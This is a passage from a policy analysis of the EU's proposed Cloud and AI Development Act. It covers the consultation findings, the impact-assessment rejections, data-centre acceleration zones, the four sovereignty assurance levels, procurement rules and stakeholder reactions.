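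The sovereignty option, which was limited to critical uses, also did not mention European providers, so a respondent could tick it believing that a well-protected American service would qualify. The company column is also hard to interpret because it mixes European and foreign firms. The form asked companies whether they had their headquarters in the EU, so the Commission could have separated the two groups, which would have shown how far European companies agreed with one another.

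Only citizens had to answer a question close to whether the act should favour European providers. They were asked whether public services should be allowed to store citizens' data with non-EU providers, and 76% said no, although they could have chosen "only if strong safeguards are in place". This shows strong support among those who replied for storing public data with EU providers, but not that they wanted private companies to buy European as well.

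### Why the missing definition mattered

Almost all respondents to the call for evidence agreed that "digital sovereignty" had no clear definition they could apply. Without one, a European provider that had proved its sovereignty in one country could not easily do so in another, and foreign providers did not know what they would have to change to qualify. Public buyers had to work out their own tests, though eight of the 13 authorities said they lacked the technical capacity to assess and buy suitable services.

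The European cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS) could have settled this. It would let a provider certify a service once for the whole EU, but the member states could not agree on the requirements for a sovereign cloud, and the scheme remained a draft. SAP, the German software company, argued that new rules were unnecessary because certification such as the EUCS was enough. The draft status of the scheme weakens that argument, since no provider could obtain an EUCS certificate in 2025.

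Those who agreed that a definition was needed disagreed about what it should say. Some authorities wanted exclusive EU jurisdiction and protection comparable to SecNumCloud, a French security certification, or to "High+", a top grade discussed for the EUCS. Others thought complete independence was unrealistic and preferred to test whether a customer could control its data, switch providers and avoid undue foreign influence. The first approach would exclude most American services from the uses it covered, while the second could admit some, so much of the argument about market access depended on the definition.

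In October 2025 the Commission published a framework for its own purchases of sovereign cloud services, with several grades of assurance for each objective. The 2026 proposal also uses a graded system, with four levels, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

### Open source

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share its code. It can reduce dependence because a customer may be able to move the same software to another provider, and a vendor cannot simply withdraw it. The software still has to run on somebody's servers, so it does not solve the problem of foreign law.

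In the Commission's figures, support for an open-source ecosystem was 74% overall and 92% among citizens. It was lowest among public authorities, at 31%, or four of the 13. The Commission nevertheless wrote in the synopsis that all groups strongly supported open source, "especially public authorities".

The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. The Commission put the result in its table on procurement, but it had asked respondents to rate open source as a way to increase cloud capacity for AI. An authority could value open code and still doubt that it would produce more data centres. On a separate question, the Commission reported that a majority (61%) of authorities, academic institutions and citizens favoured requiring code written with public money to be published. It did not break the figure down by group, and the option on the form allowed exceptions in "duly justified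 cases".

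## How did the consultation become a legislative proposal?

The Commission had planned to propose the act in late 2025 or early 2026, but did not do so until 3 June 2026, after its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had twice rejected the draft impact assessment. The Board checks whether the evidence in such assessments is good enough to support a decision, and does not judge whether the law is a good idea.

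### Two rejections and an approval

On 5 December 2025, the Council called for the act to include common criteria for sovereign cloud services. The department in charge sent a first draft to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on 10 December. The Board met on 14 January 2026 and gave a negative opinion, the first of three in its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

The Board objected that the draft did not explain why European providers were losing market share, and asked for an analysis of ordinary commercial causes such as price, quality and range of services. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because a sovereignty label will not win back many customers who left for a better product. The Board also wanted definitions of "sovereign solutions" and "EU-made", and a justification of the target for European providers' market share.

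The Board was blunter about the benefits, writing that the benefit-cost ratios were "not plausible". For example, the draft assumed that small European cloud providers would become much more energy-efficient. The Board asked how EU-funded research would achieve more than the hyperscalers' own efforts. In the final impact assessment, average power usage effectiveness (PUE) still falls to 1.12, a figure that deserves some caution.

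The second draft, of 25 February, also failed the Board's review. It still had no robust estimate of how many organisations would have to buy sovereign services, did not identify which of those services European providers were unable to offer, and left out some of the costs of switching. The draft described certain assumptions as arbitrary, including those about gains in market share and the extra price of sovereign services. The Board replied that these assumptions appeared to drive the results.

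A second negative opinion is normally final, though the department can ask the Commission's political leaders for permission to continue. *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026), the 23 March newsletter of the British trade association techUK, gave 27 May as the new publication date. The department submitted a third draft on 30 April, and the Board approved it on 8 May.

The call for evidence had described only one category of highly secure cloud capacity, but the third draft had four levels of sovereignty. Having several levels allows governments to pay for strong protection only where they need it, and some companies had asked for this in the consultation. The Board's complaints about unclear criteria probably helped to shape the final version, but they cannot be the origin of the levels, because the Commission had already used levels in the October 2025 framework for its own cloud purchases.

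The Board gave a positive opinion but still made serious requests. It wanted better justification for the assumed share of public-sector uses at each level, and a summary of costs that included moving data and adapting software. It also asked why the Commission had set its threshold for dependency at 50%. The Commission published the proposal 26 days later, which left little time for new analysis.

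### What changed between the call and the proposal?

The Commission chose a regulation and left out the independent agency that it had considered in the call.

| Subject | Call for evidence, April 2025 | Proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | A new EU agency under one option | National authorities |
| Capacity | Triple in five to seven years | Triple in five to seven years and meet demand by 2035 |
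| Permits | Remove obstacles, with no method given | Acceleration zones with a baseline permit |
| Energy | Research and possible subsidies for efficient centres | The same, plus planning of each zone's electricity needs |
| Secure cloud services | One category, for "narrowly defined" critical uses | Four levels, with the lowest required for all public purchases |
| Support for European suppliers | Help in supplying critical uses | Credit for European added value in public tenders |
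| Shared public cloud | Infrastructure owned by member states, under one option | A federation for sharing existing public capacity |

The consultation covered secure cloud services for critical uses, but the proposal would set a minimum standard for every public body that buys cloud services, including a town hall buying email.

### Acceleration zones

Every member state in which companies are adding data-centre capacity would have to designate at least one "data centre acceleration zone" within six months of the law's entry into force. Governments would have to consider the available grid capacity, the scope for clean power and storage on the site, nearby facilities that could use the waste heat, and whether to favour previously developed land over open land.

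Authorities would then prepare a baseline permit for each zone, covering the permits that data centres there commonly need. Developers would have fewer permits left to apply for and would deal with a single information point. Projects in the zones would also qualify for faster environmental assessments under a separate regulation, which was itself still a proposal in June 2026. These steps are meant to help meet the Commission's 18-month target for permits.

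However, the baseline permit excludes the grid connection, which can take longer than everything else in the main markets. For electricity, the Commission relies mostly on planning. Governments would analyse the energy needs of their zones, where appropriate, and update the analysis at least every three years. Grid operators would have to take "due account" of the analysis in their development plans.

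This could save time, because operators could start strengthening the grid before a developer applies. But taking account of a need does not oblige anyone to build a power line, and new lines take years. In the first few years, the zones will help most if governments put them where the grid already has spare capacity. Shamir and Negele had recommended something similar for AI training, with an EU body deciding on projects. The Commission would instead leave the choice of zones to national governments.

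Member states would also have to prevent speculative reservations of land and power within the zones, a practice that has made shortages worse in some places. They would set sustainability requirements using the energy and water indicators that the EU already has. Shared indicators make data centres easier to compare but do not limit how much energy or water the centres use.

Separately, the Commission could designate individual data centres as strategic projects if they were especially innovative and sustainable or helped spread capacity more evenly across the EU. Governments could subsidise these projects within EU state-aid rules, as long as the money did not replace private investment.

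The proposal also covers research on efficient data centres, European cloud software and advanced AI. For frontier AI projects involving at least three member states, the EU would at least match the computing time those states contributed, if it had enough available. Each government would have a year to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy.

Much of the funding is uncertain. Existing EU programmes "may" support the research, and support after 2027 depends on the EU's next long-term budget. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body representing employers, workers and other groups, has asked for the financing to be "secured rather than assumed". It wants cloud and AI infrastructure to be a protected priority in that budget.

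### When is capacity supposed to triple?

Five to seven years from the 2025 call meant 2030 to 2032. In March 2026, Virkkunen told Parliament that the date was 2030. In June, the Commission wrote "the next five-to-seven years" in the proposal's explanatory memorandum, which by then meant 2031 to 2033.

The target is much harder to meet by 2030 than by 2033. Tripling capacity by 2030 would require a third more capacity than the Technopolis consultants expected without a new law. Their figures for 2032 and 2036 imply about 36 GW in 2033, only 1 GW short of the target, so with a 2033 deadline the Commission could almost reach it even if the act had no effect.

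The second goal, to have the capacity the EU needs by 2035, is much harder. Under the same projections, supply that year would be about 40 GW without new measures, about 17 GW less than demand.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal would grade cloud services by "Union assurance levels", from 1 to 4. A provider would assess its own service and document the result for level 1, while an independent auditor would check the service for levels 2 to 4. The authority in the country of the provider's main EU establishment would then recognise the level. That recognition would count throughout the EU, so a European provider would no longer have to prove its sovereignty in each country.

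Providers would choose and hire their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. The Commission has tried to limit this with rules on auditor independence and the rotation of audit firms, and a ban on fees that depend on the result. The system would also depend heavily on a few national authorities, probably including those in Ireland and Luxembourg, where the largest American providers have their main European cloud businesses.

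How foreign providers are treated depends on who controls them, with control meaning the power to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. An American group therefore could not avoid the test by selling through an Irish subsidiary. Levels 1 and 2 appear to be open to foreign-controlled services that meet the criteria. Level 3 would be open to them only if the Commission had recognised the controlling country as offering sufficient safeguards. The memorandum describes no similar exception for level 4, so that level is probably for European-controlled services only.

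The United States would have difficulty gaining recognition for level 3. It would need safeguards that leave no risk of unauthorised access to EU data or of disruption to the service, which is hard to reconcile with the CLOUD Act. The Commission would also consider whether its decision that a country adequately protects personal data applies to the whole country or only to certified organisations, as the decision for the United States does.

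Each member state would carry out risk assessments to identify public-sector activities important to public order, in fields such as defence, policing, justice, energy and health. Bodies responsible for those activities could buy only services at the level required by the assessment, from 2 to 4. All other public buyers would need at least level 1. The Commission would issue guidance and expects that most public services will not need the highest levels.

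The Commission emphasises public order because it relies on the public-order exception in the WTO's procurement agreement. That exception is easier to defend for a police database than for a town hall's email, which may be one reason why ordinary purchases require only a self-assessment.

Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. But the Commission would have the power to make assessments and protective measures compulsory later for companies in highly critical sectors. It would do this through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that Parliament or the Council can block.

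### What would it cost?

Moving public systems to sovereign services would cost an estimated €86.3 billion in the upper scenario. The cost would be lower if fewer systems moved, and it depends heavily on the risk assessments. An agency that needs only level 1 may be able to keep its current supplier, while one that needs level 4 may have to move its data, rewrite software and retrain staff.

The Commission argues that public authorities would recover their costs through cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing. Some might, especially those now locked in to one supplier. But the Board found that the second draft overestimated the benefits, and in May it was still asking for better support for the assumed share of uses at each level. The savings are therefore less certain than the need to pay for migration.

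### How would governments buy cloud services?

Public buyers would have to give credit for "European added value" when they compare bids for cloud services and AI systems. A bidder could earn this credit by strengthening the EU's digital supply chain, using European technology, carrying out the necessary innovation in the EU, or using hardware designed or made there. An American company with a research centre in the EU could therefore earn some credit.

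The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for the criterion, the weighting that the General Court accepted in the Lenovo case. It also says the criterion should not be decisive, but this is hard to guarantee, because a bidder with all 15 points would beat a rival with none that scored 14 points more on price and quality combined. In most contracts, though, an eighth of the marks is a modest advantage. Few public authorities had asked for such a criterion in the consultation.

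More of them had wanted practical help with buying. Once at least two member states had approved the agreement, the Commission would be able to run purchases on behalf of national and local bodies, charging fees to cover its costs. Public bodies could also share spare capacity through a "EuroCloud Federation", normally free or at cost. Private companies could not take part.

Public bodies would have to encourage and facilitate the use of open-source software over proprietary software. The Commission would maintain a catalogue of software that these bodies share, but the preamble treats sharing as voluntary. That is weaker than the publication requirement many respondents had supported.

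The proposal does little about the hyperscalers' market power, which some respondents had called the main obstacle. The Commission is dealing with that under the Digital Markets Act. In November 2025 it opened two investigations into whether particular cloud providers should count as gatekeepers under that act, and a third into whether the act can address unfair practices in the cloud market.

### Reactions

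Industry groups mostly reacted to the proposal in line with their positions in the consultation. EUDCA, the data-centre association, called it an important step towards meeting Europe's need for computing capacity. CCIA, the technology industry association, criticised it on the day of publication in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). In a briefing updated in November, Marcelin found that several EU organisations supported the plan, while those who criticised it as discriminatory were mostly from outside the EU.

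Connect Europe (2026), the telecom operators' association, welcomed the proposal but objected to restricting faster procedures to special zones. It warned of a "two-speed" system in which useful projects outside the zones would wait longer and a few large companies would crowd out smaller ones inside them. Its members would benefit from wider rules, since they run many smaller sites close to users. But the concern about crowding out is reasonable, because hyperscalers are best able to fill a large new zone quickly.

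In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) concluded that the proposal was more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build up open-source, interoperable European technology. They argued that the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a matter of sovereignty but regulates it as a matter of information security. A security assessment determines whether one activity is sensitive, but dependence can also build up through thousands of ordinary purchases, none of which would look risky on its own.

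CCIA and Open Future described different parts of the same system. CCIA's complaint about discrimination has some basis at levels 3 and 4, where American companies would face real barriers because of who controls them. But if most public services need only the lower levels, as the Commission expects, those companies could keep most of their public customers. Warso and Irion have the stronger case on the likely effect on the market, unless member states assign the higher levels much more widely than the Commission expects.

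### Parliament and Council

The proposal is going through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council have equal power. In Parliament, a committee normally works from a draft report by one of its members, the rapporteur, and votes on amendments. National governments negotiate their position in the Council. The two institutions must then agree on the same text, usually after talks that include the Commission.

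Members of Parliament presented a report on the proposal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). This was probably the rapporteur's draft. The members wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and to help its technology industry compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Commission has a similar aim.

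Agreement may be harder in the Council. Its members asked for common sovereignty criteria in December 2025, but they had already failed to agree on such criteria for the EU cloud certification scheme (EUCS). The assurance levels reopen that dispute. They also depend partly on the EUCS, because the Commission based some of the criteria on the draft scheme. The Commission has said that work on the scheme will resume.

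The length of the negotiations also affects the capacity target, because the deadline for creating zones is counted from the law's entry into force. Even if the law took effect on 1 January 2027, governments would have until July 2027 to designate their zones. If a data centre then took three years to open, the low end of the range most operators gave in the consultation, it would start operating in mid-2030.
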